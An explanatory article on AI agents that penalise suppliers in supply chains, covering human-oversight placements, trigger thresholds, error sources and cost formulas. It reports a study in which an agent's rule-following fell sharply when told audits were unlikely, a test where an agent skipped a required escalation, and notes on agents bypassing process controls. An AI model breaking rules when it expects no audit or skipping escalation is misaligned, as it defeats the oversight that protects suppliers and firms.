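# AI agents that enforce compliance rules in supply chains, and the human oversight they need

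## What does it mean for an AI agent to enforce a compliance rule?

A compliance rule is a requirement of law, contract or company policy that a company's business partners, such as suppliers, carriers or marketplace sellers, must meet. Companies have long monitored their partners for breaches, and an employee usually decided how to respond. Some companies now leave that decision to an AI agent, which is software built on a learned model, usually a language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. The agent enforces a compliance rule when it responds to a suspected breach with a step that disadvantages the partner, such as holding a shipment or closing a seller's account.

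*Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents* (Zhang, 2026), an article for procurement professionals, describes a shift from advisory systems, which recommend purchases for a buyer to make, to execution systems, which place the orders themselves. Zhang's examples are purchases, but the distinction also applies to penalties. Few studies directly examine language-model agents that penalise suppliers. Most real cases involve older automated systems with fixed rules, and much of the writing on agents consists of definitions and hypothetical scenarios.

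### The parties and the rules

The enforcing firm sets or applies the rule, and the agent acts on its behalf. The affected party is the supplier, seller, carrier or courier against whom the firm enforces the rule. Many rules also protect people outside the transaction, such as garment workers or the eventual users of a product. An unnoticed violation harms these people, while a false alarm, meaning a signal of a violation where there was none, harms the affected party.

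Some compliance rules come from legislation. The US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021 presumes that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region involve forced labour, and bars them from import unless the importer proves otherwise. US sanctions rules forbid dealings with a company if sanctioned persons own half or more of it, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. Under the EU's product safety regulation, a firm may sell most consumer goods in the EU only if a business established there takes on defined safety duties for them.

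The EU's deforestation rule shows how a legal requirement becomes something software can check. It applies from 30 December 2026, or six months later for many small firms, and covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood. According to the law firm Matheson's briefing *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026), a business that first places such products on the EU market must show that they are deforestation-free and that their production complied with local law. To count as deforestation-free, the goods must come from land that was not deforested after 31 December 2020, where "forest" means more than half a hectare with trees over five metres tall and canopy cover above 10 percent, according to *Amazonē cērt mežus, Latvijā lec skaidas* (2026) on the Latvian news site Jauns.lv.

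Other rules come from private companies. A retailer's contract may allow it to fine a supplier a set percentage of the value of goods that arrive outside an agreed delivery window. Amazon's marketplace policy requires that fewer than 1 percent of a seller's orders end in negative feedback, a claim under Amazon's guarantee or a card chargeback.

These rules differ in how much judgement they need. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, a study of automation in Dutch government agencies, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) observed that a law with an if/then structure translates easily into an algorithm, while a law that only lists interests to weigh does not. A rule setting a delivery window has the if/then form, but a rule against forced labour mostly does not, because somebody has to work out whether workers could refuse or leave. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de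 Assis and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier software agents in supply chains depended on handwritten rules and structured data, and often struggled with anything else. Language models can read audit reports and correspondence, so firms can try to automate rules that older software could not apply at all, though with no guarantee that the models will apply them correctly.

### A fictional retailer

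A hypothetical clothing retailer has 2,000 suppliers. Its contracts let a supplier pass work to another factory only if the supplier declares it and the factory is on the retailer's authorised list. The retailer runs an agent that looks for undeclared subcontracting. The agent reads order sizes, factory capacities, prices, shipping papers and inspection reports, and scores each order on how likely it is that the supplier sent the work elsewhere. It can then hold the shipment or suspend the supplier.

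The practice the agent looks for, unauthorised subcontracting, was common in at least one large sample. *Can Brands Claim Ignorance?* (Caro, Lane and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2021) studied 32,477 clothing orders from 226 factories, delivered to 30 buyers between October 2013 and May 2014. Suppliers had sent 36.4 percent of the orders to unauthorised factories without telling the buyer. Some factories never did this, some did it with every order, and others did it occasionally.

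The company that supplied the data for that study imposed no penalty for unauthorised subcontracting and did not tell suppliers it was recording the practice, so they kept telling its auditors where the work had gone. Suppliers that expect a suspension have a reason to stop telling them, so the retailer's enforcement agent would probably have worse data than the researchers had. Undeclared subcontracting can hide terrible conditions. Caro and colleagues cite a factory in China that diverted an Australian brand's production to a site in North Korea that used forced labour. But an unauthorised factory may also have decent conditions, and the researchers treat unauthorised subcontracting as a proxy for risk. The agent could therefore be right about the breach and still punish a supplier whose workers were never in danger.

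A firm can use such a score without punishing anyone. The researchers suggest that brands could flag risky orders before placing them with a factory, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. The brand could then ask about the factory's workload or move the delivery date.

### Watching, judging, deciding and acting

"Compliance automation" is a loose label for several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a system does into four functions: acquiring information (watching), analysing it (judging), selecting a decision (deciding) and implementing the action (acting). Designers can automate each function to a different level. The retailer's agent watches when it collects shipping papers, judges when it turns them into a score, decides when it picks a hold over a suspension or doing nothing, and acts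 when it blocks the goods in the warehouse system.

A firm can automate the monitoring and leave the other three tasks to its staff. That separation disappears once the firm adds a trigger, a condition (usually a threshold) under which a signal leads to an enforcement action. Suppose the retailer's software suspends every supplier whose score passes 90 out of 100. Nobody weighs the evidence on the day of a suspension. The people who designed the monitoring in effect decided a large number of cases without seeing them, when they chose which data to collect, how much each item should count, and where to put the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 80 would suspend more suppliers even if none of them had changed their conduct.

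Bovens and Zouridis describe how the Netherlands automated speeding fines in 1990. Before then, a police officer stopped the car and could let the driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could later consider the circumstances. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computers issued a fixed fine without human intervention. Drivers could no longer get a warning, or a lower fine for showing that a traffic sign had been missing. An official looked at the case only if the driver appealed. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that discretion had moved to the system designers and legal staff who turn a law's vague terms into definitions and decision trees. These people can also misread the law. In the Dutch student finance system, they built in an interpretation of the travel expense rules that the administrative court did not accept.

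The same study also gives the case for automation. Under the old student grant system, the head of the department sometimes refused applicants a grant because they had arrived by car. Software would not consider how an applicant arrived. Similarly, a supplier that has fallen out with its account manager might well prefer a fixed threshold to the manager's judgement.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself a decision when the score plays a determining role in whether a lender grants a loan. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions, but the referring court had found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that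 if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would escape the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not explain the score because it generally does not have the information to do so.

The judgment interprets data protection law, which protects natural persons, so it does not directly help a supplier that is a company. Its reasoning still suggests that the retailer could check how often staff depart from the score. If they suspend nearly every supplier the agent flags, the score probably determines who is suspended, regardless of the written procedure. High agreement does not prove this, since staff would also agree with a score that was nearly always right. The retailer would have to look at what staff examined before agreeing.

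### Enforcement actions, from mild to severe

How much this matters depends on what the agent can do to the affected party. The list below ranks these actions from mild to severe, based on reasoning about typical cases, but particular contracts or goods can change the order.

| Enforcement action | Cost to the affected party | How easily the firm can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for documents | Staff time | Easily: the firm withdraws the request |
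| Shipment hold | Delay, storage, possibly a missed season | Easily in the first days, poorly once the goods lose value |
| Withheld payment | Shortage of cash | Easily on paper, by paying late with interest |
| Fine | Loss of money | By refund, usually after a dispute |
| Suspension | Loss of all new orders while it lasts | Partly: the firm can reinstate the supplier, but the missed orders are gone |
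| Termination | Loss of the customer | Poorly: the supplier may have dismissed staff or closed |
| Report to an authority | Investigation, legal penalties, damaged reputation | Hardly at all: the firm can correct the report but cannot end an investigation |

More severe enforcement actions are usually harder to undo. Financial ones are an exception, since a firm can reverse even a large fine more completely than a suspension. But a withheld payment that a multinational would barely notice can leave a small factory unable to pay wages, and paying later does not repair the harm. Zhang warns that small suppliers are especially exposed to delayed payments and chargebacks, and lack the leverage to renegotiate terms.

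Timing also changes the ranking. A two-week hold on plain T-shirts costs little, but the same hold on winter coats in November may destroy most of their value. The mildest action is also not always the safest for the enforcing firm. If a supplier does belong to a sanctioned owner, requesting documents while still paying the invoice may break the law.

### Where a person can stand

A person can oversee these enforcement actions in three ways. With case-by-case approval, often called having a human "in the loop", a person must approve each action before it takes effect. With a human "on the loop", the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The third way is for a person to review actions after they have taken effect.

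These arrangements differ in practice when the person is busy, asleep or on holiday. Under case-by-case approval, the retailer's shipment keeps moving until someone responds. If a person is only watching, the hold goes ahead unless they step in. With later review, the goods may have sat in the warehouse for a week before anyone reviews the hold.

One system can use different positions for different actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a hypothetical procurement agent that reorders routine goods on its own within set limits. When a supplier proposes a multi-year exclusive contract above the agent's threshold, the system stops and shows a procurement director the evidence and the reason for the referral. The director then approves, rejects or changes the deal. The system logs everything the agent does for later compliance review. The retailer could likewise let its agent request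 documents freely but require a manager's approval for suspensions.

A person's formal role in a decision can differ from their role in practice. Bovens and Zouridis report that by the early 1980s, Dutch student grant officers were formally responsible for each decision but in practice pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. In *AI Compliance*, an opinion article on supply chains, Yanisky-Ravid and Basri (2026) argue that overseers need training, relevant information and the authority to pause an action, and that an approval button does not provide these. Evidence is needed to show whether overseers who have all three actually catch mistakes.

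Later review can miss wrongful holds, depending on how cases reach the reviewer. If the retailer's staff look only at complaints, as with the Dutch fines, they will never see the supplier that accepted a wrongful hold without complaint because it feared losing the account. They will see some undisputed holds if they check a random sample.

### Authority and autonomy

Trumpler and colleagues distinguish an agent's authority, which determines the decisions it may make, from its autonomy, which is how independently it makes them. An agent that gains the power to do more has gained authority, though it is easy to describe it as "more autonomous". In an example from *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), a police officer has the authority to make arrests, and whether the officer must radio a superior first is a matter of autonomy.

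An agent's authority and autonomy can vary separately. If the retailer's agent could terminate any of the 2,000 suppliers but needed a manager's approval each time, it would have great authority and little autonomy. An agent that sent hundreds of document requests a day without any employee reading them would have high autonomy, but little authority if requesting documents was all it could do. Suppliers are most at risk when an agent has both broad authority and high autonomy, because an error can then do serious damage before anyone sees it.

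*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Autonomy is therefore a design choice rather than a by-product of a more capable model. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that low autonomy is often intentional in high-stakes work because it preserves checkpoints and human decisions. Trumpler and colleagues propose a numerical score for autonomy.

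*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" to mean all the tools and permissions an agent has and the systems it can communicate with. This may include more than the firm meant to authorise. If company policy allows the retailer's agent only to hold and suspend, but its login also lets it terminate contracts, the policy restrains the agent only to the extent that it follows instructions. Zhang recommends encoding spending limits, approved supplier lists and escalation triggers in machine-readable form before automated execution begins.

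An authority limit is a fixed bound on what the agent may do without escalation. To escalate is to stop and pass the case to a person. *Think Before You Act* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a procurement agent is about to submit a $45,000 order to a verified supplier. The order is irreversible and exceeds a $10,000 threshold, so the agent suspends it, sends a structured message to the supply chain manager and records the event. The order goes out only after the manager approves it.

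A spending limit works better for purchases than for penalties. Suspending a supplier costs the retailer almost nothing on the day, so a spending limit would never stop its agent from doing it. The retailer would need other limits, such as on how many suppliers the agent may suspend in a day, how long a hold may last without a person's approval, or how much of a supplier's income the agent may put at risk.

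## How does a monitoring signal become a penalty?

Suppose the clothing retailer's agent suspects that a supplier sent part of an order for 40,000 shirts to an undeclared factory. Before the agent can act, someone must have written the contract's rule in a form that software can apply. The system then gathers data, matches them to a supplier, infers a violation, checks whether the trigger condition is met, carries out an action, notifies the supplier and logs the case. Errors can enter at each of these steps. Most of the evidence about these errors comes from tests on access permissions, customer service, purchasing and insurance rules. Those tests did not involve penalties on real suppliers, so applying their results to the retailer is an inference.

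### Writing the rule

The software version of the retailer's subcontracting rule has to check whether the supplier declared each factory that worked on an order and whether that factory is on the authorised list. Somebody has to decide whether a laundry that washes finished jeans counts as a factory. If the software counts laundries but the contract's drafters did not mean to include them, the agent will find a breach whenever a supplier uses an undeclared laundry.

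Language models can do much of this translation. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a system that turns policy documents into executable rules, which closely matched rules written by people. Ambiguous text could still produce incomplete or wrong rules, and the rule format might not capture conditions about time or probability. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models sometimes invent entities or attributes when they write access rules.

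Back-translation is one way to catch such errors. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a translator that sees only the finished rule describes it in plain language, and the system compares that description with the original requirement. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) tested back-translation on 120 rules that had been deliberately altered to name something broader than their source sentences did, such as a whole patient record instead of one item. The check found 109 of them and wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of 610 correct rules. A similar error in the retailer's system would be a rule that suspends a whole supplier when the contract allows action against only one factory.

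Back-translation cannot reveal a requirement that nobody encoded, because there is no rule to translate. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also warns that a wrong assumption about the data can produce a rule that never matches anything and triggers no error message. Suppose the retailer's rule excuses factories marked "approved", but the database marks them "authorised". The exemption would never apply, and the agent would penalise suppliers that had complied.

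### From data to a suspected breach

Some of the data the agent gathers next will be missing or out of date. If the retailer last recorded the supplier's capacity two years ago, before the supplier bought more sewing machines, an order the supplier can easily handle will look too big.

Then the system has to match each document to a company. A shipping document may name "Sunrise Garments Unit 2" while the supplier declared "Sunrise Apparel Ltd". If these are the same factory, the software may wrongly report an undeclared subcontractor. If two unrelated firms share a name, it may attribute one firm's violations to the other. Such an identity error is especially harmful because all the evidence that follows can be accurate and still be about the wrong company.

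The agent infers a violation by interpreting the matched data. It might calculate that the supplier could sew only 25,000 shirts in the time available and conclude that another factory made the rest. But the supplier may have worked overtime or started early.

An agent can also miss a violation because it never makes the right comparison. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had language-model agents run a simulated business for a year, and some of the simulated suppliers charged for a full order but delivered only part of it. No message showed the ordered and delivered quantities side by side. In the run that the study describes, an agent using GPT-5.5 never compared the warehouse stock with its orders. GPT-5.5 sent 17 orders to such suppliers over the year.

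### From the trigger to the log

The shirt order scores 92 out of 100, just over the retailer's suspension threshold of 90. One mistyped shipping weight could raise a supplier's score from 89 to 91 and lose it its orders. The threshold may also be too low for so severe an action.

The agent now sends a command to the purchasing system. It may choose the wrong action, or the right action may have wider effects than anyone intended. For example, blocking the supplier's account could also stop payment for goods already delivered. If the connection fails while the agent is issuing a fine and it resends the command, the supplier may pay twice.

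The supplier should then receive a notice, but it may go to an old address or explain too little. The supplier knows which factories it used, so it is often the first to be able to spot a mistaken identity. It has nothing to correct if the notice mentions only a "policy violation", but naming the order, the factory and the evidence might settle the matter in a day.

Finally, the system logs the case. *Agent-Native Applications* recommends connecting the records of the agent's instructions, retrieved data, tool calls and policy decisions to the resulting action in a single path. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) points out that a language model reconstructs its reasons afterwards, and they may not reflect how it reached the answer. The retailer should also store the data as they stood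 on the day of the decision, since a later correction to the capacity figure would otherwise make that decision impossible to reconstruct.

Small error rates add up along this path. If gathering, matching, inferring, testing and acting each went right 98 percent of the time, and the errors were independent, about one case in ten would contain at least one error. Not all of these errors would change the outcome. An error in the written rule is worse in one respect, because it affects every case the rule covers.

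### Fixed rules, scores and language models

Now suppose a flood closed the supplier's factory, and the supplier moved the shirts to a neighbouring factory that is not on the list. The supplier phoned the retailer's local inspector, who mentioned the flood in a report. The contract does not cover floods. What happens to the supplier depends on how the retailer built its system.

Software with fixed rules would find an unlisted factory and suspend the supplier. It would do the same for every supplier in that position, and an auditor could see exactly why. Fixed rules can also handle complicated exceptions, provided that someone has written them down. Suppose a supplier must declare a subcontractor (A), unless the order is under 500 pieces (B). Children's clothing (C) does not qualify for the small-order exemption, and no declaration is necessary if the retailer chose the factory itself (D).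 The supplier complies if this expression is true:

A or (B and not C) or D

Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, compared a fixed-rule engine with language models on exceptions of this kind. One test used a fictional law on certifying spacecraft crews. Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right in March 2026 and 67 in April, with the same prompt and model name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 to 60. The engine got all 68 right both times. However, its maker, Aethis, published the study, and the researchers graded every system against the rules the engine ran. Its perfect score therefore shows consistency, and the researchers acknowledge that it would apply a badly written rule just as consistently. The changes in the language models' scores matter more for the retailer, because an accuracy figure from one month may no longer hold the next.

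A smart contract is a fixed-rule program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. In a simple hypothetical example, a buyer of frozen prawns deposits the payment with the program, and a sensor in the container records the temperature. The program pays the seller if the readings stay below −18°C and otherwise returns the money. The readings are its only information about the prawns, so a faulty sensor could cost an honest seller the whole payment.

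*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a much larger system of smart contracts for AI agents. Agents would put up a deposit, and the system could confiscate it or suspend their payments if they broke the rules. The proposal includes a body to settle disputes before any irreversible action, which a simple payment contract lacks. It is a working paper from the NetX Foundation about its own technology and has not been peer reviewed. Its case study is a design exercise.

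An agent can follow a written policy perfectly and still produce the wrong result if the policy differs from what the firm wanted. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in simulated airline and retail customer service. One store's written policy let customers exchange an item only for a different version of the same product. A customer who received a broken chair therefore could not exchange it for an identical one, although the store's true policy allowed this. Choi and colleagues call the result "compliant but wrong" and note that software which intercepts an agent's forbidden actions would enforce the flawed policy too. Their own system revises its interpretation of a policy after feedback from a developer. It closed up to 82 percent of the gap to an agent with human-written clarifications, but it still needs a person to notice that the outcome was wrong.

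A statistical score with a threshold handles the flood differently, because the model behind it has learned from past orders which patterns tend to accompany undeclared subcontracting. It would probably give the order a high score because of the lost capacity and the new shipping origin. That score may correctly indicate that the work moved, but it does not measure whether the supplier had a good excuse. Most such models also score every case, no matter how much it differs from past orders.

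Rombach and colleagues recommend conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers. The system can refer a case to a person when the set contains more than one answer. The method relies on new cases resembling those used to calibrate it, so it offers less protection against an unprecedented event.

A language model that reads the evidence and applies a written policy could take the inspector's report into account. It might not penalise the supplier, because the retailer would not want to punish a supplier for saving an order from a flood. It might also suspend the supplier because the policy contains no such exception, or refer the case to a person. Of the three designs, only this one can use an explanation that nobody planned for, but its response is the hardest to predict.

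*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that policies written for employees often allow several defensible readings in borderline cases. For example, agents disagreed about whether a customer could change an otherwise unchangeable flight by upgrading the cabin first. An employee can ask a supervisor or recall how colleagues handled a similar case, but an agent often has only the text. *DRIP-R* (2026), a test based on a real retailer's policy documents, notes that earlier tests mostly relied on short, simplified policies, so good results may not carry over to a real supplier manual.

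Wording can matter as well. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested agents acting as a company's purchasing assistant. Gemini 3 Flash's rule-following fell from 100 percent to 34 percent when instructions that stated a rule as a command also said that an audit was "unlikely but possible" and that the fine was $2,400. An enforcement manual that describes how rarely the firm audits its own decisions might have a similar effect on the agent applying it, though the study tested only purchases.

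Firms can combine these designs. Simpson and colleagues use a language model to write the rules and fixed software to apply them, so experts can test the rules before any case arises. This makes errors easier to find, but the fixed software can't read the inspector's report during a flood, as a language model could.

### An agent that checks its own plans

*Think Before You Act* keeps the language model in charge of each case and adds a check before it acts. The agent states what it intends to do, retrieves the relevant rules, reasons about whether they permit the action, and chooses one of three outcomes:

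- It proceeds if the action complies with every rule.
- It corrects itself if a changed version would comply, and then checks the new version.
- It escalates if the action is forbidden or irreversible, or if it cannot tell whether the rules allow it.

The rules come in four layers. Some apply to all agents, some to one workflow, some to a single agent, and some only in temporary situations such as a supply disruption. When rules conflict, the one from the more general layer takes precedence. Each time, the system inserts the applicable rules and the reason for each into the agent's instructions.

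The test used a supermarket supply chain system called Flowr. It included three scenarios besides the $45,000 purchase order, which the agent was supposed to escalate. In the first, a forecasting agent was about to retrieve sales data, which its read-only role allowed. In the second, a supplier coordination agent that had received a manipulative input was about to contact a supplier outside the verified registry, and was supposed to switch to a verified one. In the third, a replenishment agent was about to replace one supplier with another during a supply disruption, when a temporary rule required a person to make that decision regardless of the order's value.

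Each scenario ran ten times with different wording, and the agents decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs. The study reports perfect escalation precision because all 19 escalations were justified. But the agents should have escalated in 20 runs, so one $45,000 order apparently did not go to a manager. The other error came in the scenario with the unverified supplier. In both cases, the agent retrieved the right rules and recognised the problem, but then drew the wrong conclusion.

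Two of the rules also overlap. One requires human confirmation for every irreversible action and lists purchase orders as an example. The other requires approval only for orders above $10,000. Read literally, the first rule would send even a $50 order to a manager, which makes the $10,000 threshold pointless. No scenario included a small order, so the test does not show which rule an agent would follow.

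The scenarios concern buying, and none involves penalising a supplier. A more relevant test for the retailer would be to give the agent evidence that looks strong but is mistaken, such as a shipping document from a different company with the same name, and see whether it escalated the suspension to a person. An agent could follow all its rules about suspensions and still not notice that it had the wrong supplier.

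Researchers also disagree about whether an agent should check itself. *Think Before You Act* argues that an agent which reasons about a rule's purpose can apply it to situations that the rule's author did not foresee, as a good employee would. Ruan argues that separate parts of the system should plan, carry out and evaluate actions, so that no agent does all three. The missed escalation supports Ruan's concern, because the agent approved its plan with the same reasoning that produced it. *Think Before You Act* also recommends a fixed software check as a backup where a firm needs certainty. Such a check would be easy to add for the spending limit, since the purchasing system could reject any order above $10,000 that lacks a manager's approval.

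### A process that rules out skipped approvals

Rombach and colleagues extend this idea from a single limit to the whole procedure, in a design they call "compliance by construction". It relies on a process model, a formal map of the steps in a procedure and the order in which they may happen. In their example, when a drug manufacturer finds a contaminated raw material, staff must classify how serious the problem is, contain it, find the cause, and propose a remedy for someone else to approve. Many current agents receive such a procedure as text in their instructions and may depart from it. In the proposed design, separate software tracks each case and offers the agent only the steps the map allows at that point.

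The software also checks the form of the agent's answers. The agent must classify each problem as "minor", "major" or "critical", and a critical problem requires notifying the regulator. If an answer breaks these requirements, the software sends it back with a description of the fault.

The retailer's map could start with a flagged order, then require evidence, the supplier's reply and a manager's approval before a suspension. Since no path leads straight from the flag to the suspension, the agent could not skip the approval, however convincing its reasoning seemed.

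This does not make the judgement correct. The agent might mistake a declared laundry for an undeclared factory and classify the case as a serious breach. It might then misread the supplier's reply, and the manager might approve the suspension after reading only the agent's summary. Every step would be in the right order and the log would be complete, even though the supplier was innocent. The software can verify that "serious breach" is a permitted answer and that a manager approved the suspension, but not that a breach took place.

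Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that simple checks on an answer's form are easy to verify but catch little, while more useful checks, such as whether a remedy addresses the real cause, require judgement. They would therefore keep separate monitoring for errors of substance. Their paper is a research agenda, and they have not yet shown that the full design is practical.

The guarantee also depends on the agent being unable to bypass the process. *Agent-Native Applications* likewise assumes, in its claims about enforcement, that every relevant interaction passes through the layer that controls it. If the retailer's agent can log in to the purchasing system and suspend suppliers directly, the map will not stop it.

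### How sure should the firm be before it acts?

All of these designs need a threshold for acting, whether a programmer sets it as a number or a language model applies it implicitly. A reasonable threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that the supplier is guilty, W the loss from penalising an innocent supplier, and M the loss that the firm prevents by penalising a guilty one. On average, acting prevents a loss of p × M and causes a loss of (1 − p) × W. It is worthwhile when

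p × M > (1 − p) × W

which rearranges to

p > W / (W + M)

Suppose that wrongly suspending a supplier costs $300,000 in lost orders and disruption, and that suspending a guilty one prevents $100,000 of harm. Suspension is then worthwhile on average only if the probability of guilt is above a threshold of 300,000 / 400,000, or 75 percent. If a wrongful shipment hold costs $5,000 and a justified one prevents the same $100,000, the threshold is 5,000 / 105,000, or about 5 percent. The table shows the average net benefit of each action compared with doing nothing.

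| Probability of guilt | Suspension | Shipment hold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$280,000 | +$250 |
| 50% | −$100,000 | +$47,500 |
| 75% | $0 | +$73,750 |
| 90% | +$60,000 | +$89,500 |

The hold does better in every row. The 75 percent threshold only shows when suspension is better than doing nothing. In this example, a hold prevents just as much harm at a much lower cost, so the retailer would have reason to prefer suspension only if it prevented something a hold could not, such as further violations on later orders.

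A low threshold also means many wrongful holds. Among shipments with a 5 percent probability of guilt, 19 out of 20 suppliers are innocent. Holding these shipments is still justified under the formula because each wrongful hold costs so little, but that cost depends on the goods. If a hold on winter coats in November would cost an innocent supplier $60,000, the threshold rises to 37.5 percent. A trigger that uses the same threshold for coats and plain T-shirts will therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

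The formula also needs a real probability, and a monitoring score may not be one. If only 60 percent of the suppliers that score 90 out of 100 are guilty, then p is 0.6 for those suppliers, and suspending them does more harm than good. The retailer can learn the probability of guilt at each score only by investigating a sample of suppliers with that score, including some that it did not penalise.

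The result also depends on whose losses the retailer counts. Most of the $300,000 loss from a wrongful suspension falls on the supplier. If the retailer bears only $20,000 of it and ignores the rest, its threshold drops from 75 percent to about 17 percent. It would then profit from suspending suppliers with a 20 percent probability of guilt, even though four out of five of them would be innocent.

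## Why do firms let software enforce rules without approval, and how far has it gone?

A manager who reads each case before a suspension might notice that a shipping document belongs to a different company, or phone the supplier and hear about the flood. Firms may still give up this check because they have too many cases to read, because waiting could do harm, or because they don't trust their own managers to be fair. Most of the evidence on how far they have gone concerns older automated systems rather than language-model agents, and much of it comes from companies that run or sell the software.

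### Too many cases to read

Amazon said in announcing its *Trustworthy Shopping Experience Report* that its software scans billions of attempted changes to product pages every day. Checking just one billion of them by hand, at ten seconds each, would take about 350,000 people working eight-hour shifts, so most changes would go unchecked without software.

There is a strong case for automatic monitoring, but people need to approve only the cases the software flags. In its 2025 risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act, Amazon reported removing 613,295 unsafe product listings in the first half of that year because of public recalls, or about 3,400 a day. At five minutes per removal, roughly 35 people on duty each day could approve them all. Amazon could afford that, but approving every other kind of removal as well would cost far more, and the same staff might do more good investigating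 difficult cases.

Volume matters less to the clothing retailer. If its 2,000 suppliers each deliver 12 orders a year and the agent flags 5 percent of those orders, that makes 1,200 cases a year, or about five per working day. One or two managers could read those before any supplier loses an order. Fines for late delivery are harder to review, because any of the 24,000 deliveries could arrive late and each fine may be too small to justify a manager's time.

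A learned model becomes useful when the evidence consists of text or pictures, such as a product description or a scanned inspection report. A large number of cases alone does not require an AI agent, because a fixed rule can compare 24,000 arrival times with 24,000 delivery windows.

### Harm while a case waits

Suppose a laboratory finds salmonella in a shipment of chicken on Friday evening, and the manager who must approve any hold is away until Monday morning. Shops could sell the chicken all weekend. If the software blocks the shipment at once and the test turns out to be wrong, the supplier loses a few days' sales.

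Payments to sanctioned parties raise a similar problem, since money is hard to recover once sent, and US authorities can fine a firm that did not know whom it was paying. The EU's 2024 regulation on instant payments requires the money to arrive within ten seconds, which is too fast for anyone to investigate a suspicious match. The regulation has banks check their customers against EU sanctions lists at least once a day instead of screening each instant payment. Firms can sometimes also move a check to a point where a person has time to review the result.

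The earlier formula for when to act can be extended to show when to act without approval. Let p again be the probability that the partner is guilty and W the loss from penalising an innocent one. Let h be the harm a guilty partner causes per hour while the case waits, t the number of hours it waits, c the cost of the review, and r the share of false alarms that the reviewer catches. If the reviewer never clears a guilty partner, acting without approval is better on average when

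p × h × t + c > (1 − p) × r × W

The left side is the cost of the review and the wait for it, and the right side is the loss from wrongful penalties that the reviewer would have prevented. The table uses invented figures: a 30 percent probability of guilt, a $50 review, and a reviewer who catches 80 percent of false alarms.

| Case | Harm per hour | Wait | Loss if wrongful | Cost of approval | Loss prevented by approval |
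|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on chicken, manager away | $2,000 | 60 hours | $20,000 | $36,050 | $11,200 |
| Hold on chicken, manager on call | $2,000 | 1 hour | $20,000 | $650 | $11,200 |
| Suspension for undeclared subcontracting | $20 | 60 hours | $300,000 | $410 | $168,000 |

The software should act alone only in the first case. If a manager is on call, it should not act alone even for the same chicken, so an argument from urgency may really be about weekend staffing. Urgency does not justify letting the software impose the suspension alone, because a weekend's delay would do little harm compared with a mistake.

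Most urgent cases need only a fixed rule. If a laboratory reports salmonella, or a payee's name and registration number match a sanctions list, someone has already made the difficult judgement and the software just has to act on it. Recalls are mostly like this too, although finding the recalled product can be hard. Amazon lists human error, misspelled brand names and deliberate evasion among the reasons recalled products remain in its store, and says it depends on the quality of the public recall notice. A learned model could help recognise a product that a seller has relisted under another name.

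Software also needs more than a fixed rule to act before anyone complains. In one 2025 case, Amazon used signals from social media and other retailers to predict that counterfeiters would target a popular new product. It blocked the infringing listings eight days before the brand owner shared its intellectual property with Amazon. The announcement gives no count of lawful listings that the system blocked by mistake.

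### Favouritism and equal treatment

A buyer whose bonus depends on low prices has a reason to overlook a breach by the cheapest supplier, while a small supplier with no friend in the purchasing department may get the full penalty for the same breach. People with discretion can also base decisions on something irrelevant, like the Dutch official who refused grants to students for arriving by car.

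A fixed threshold treats two suppliers with the same data alike. The retailer could still exempt a favoured supplier in the settings, but an auditor is more likely to find that exemption than a breach that a buyer chose to ignore.

People outside the firm can also abuse enforcement. Amazon says that some owners of intellectual property file abusive complaints to harm competitors, and that its investigators assess infringement claims to guard against this. Software that removed a listing after every complaint would help dishonest competitors, so human review makes the treatment of sellers fairer here.

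Equal treatment is also a reason to prefer fixed rules to language models, whose results can change from one month to the next, as they did in the test by Simpson and colleagues.

But a fixed rule can make the same mistake with everyone. Black Enterprise's *As Amazon’s Marketplace Grows, Sellers Face New Compliance Challenges* (2026), which draws on a law firm for Amazon sellers, quotes an account manager as saying that describing clothing as "anti-microbial" can quickly trigger a pesticide review. A rule that looks for the word will flag every T-shirt described that way. A language model could use the rest of the description to work out that the product is a shirt.

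Human enforcement is also slow, which hurts even innocent suppliers. If the retailer's agent holds a shipment because a certificate is missing, it could release the goods minutes after the supplier uploads the certificate, while a manager might not get to it for days. This is a good reason to automate the release of holds, which a firm can do while still requiring approval to impose them.

### What firms have deployed

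Software can recommend an enforcement action, act within limits, or act alone. It acts within limits if it can take a temporary or mild step but must leave anything further to a person. The table sorts the main deployments into these three groups, based mostly on the companies' own descriptions and on common practice.

| Deployment | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon listing removals | Acts alone in most cases | Review some listings and hear appeals |
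| Amazon seller suspensions | Scores accumulated violations | Contact sellers at risk of suspension |
| Etsy listing removals | Detects violations, with a varying role in removal | Review some cases |
| Sanctions screening of payments | Acts within limits by stopping the payment | Release or reject the payment |
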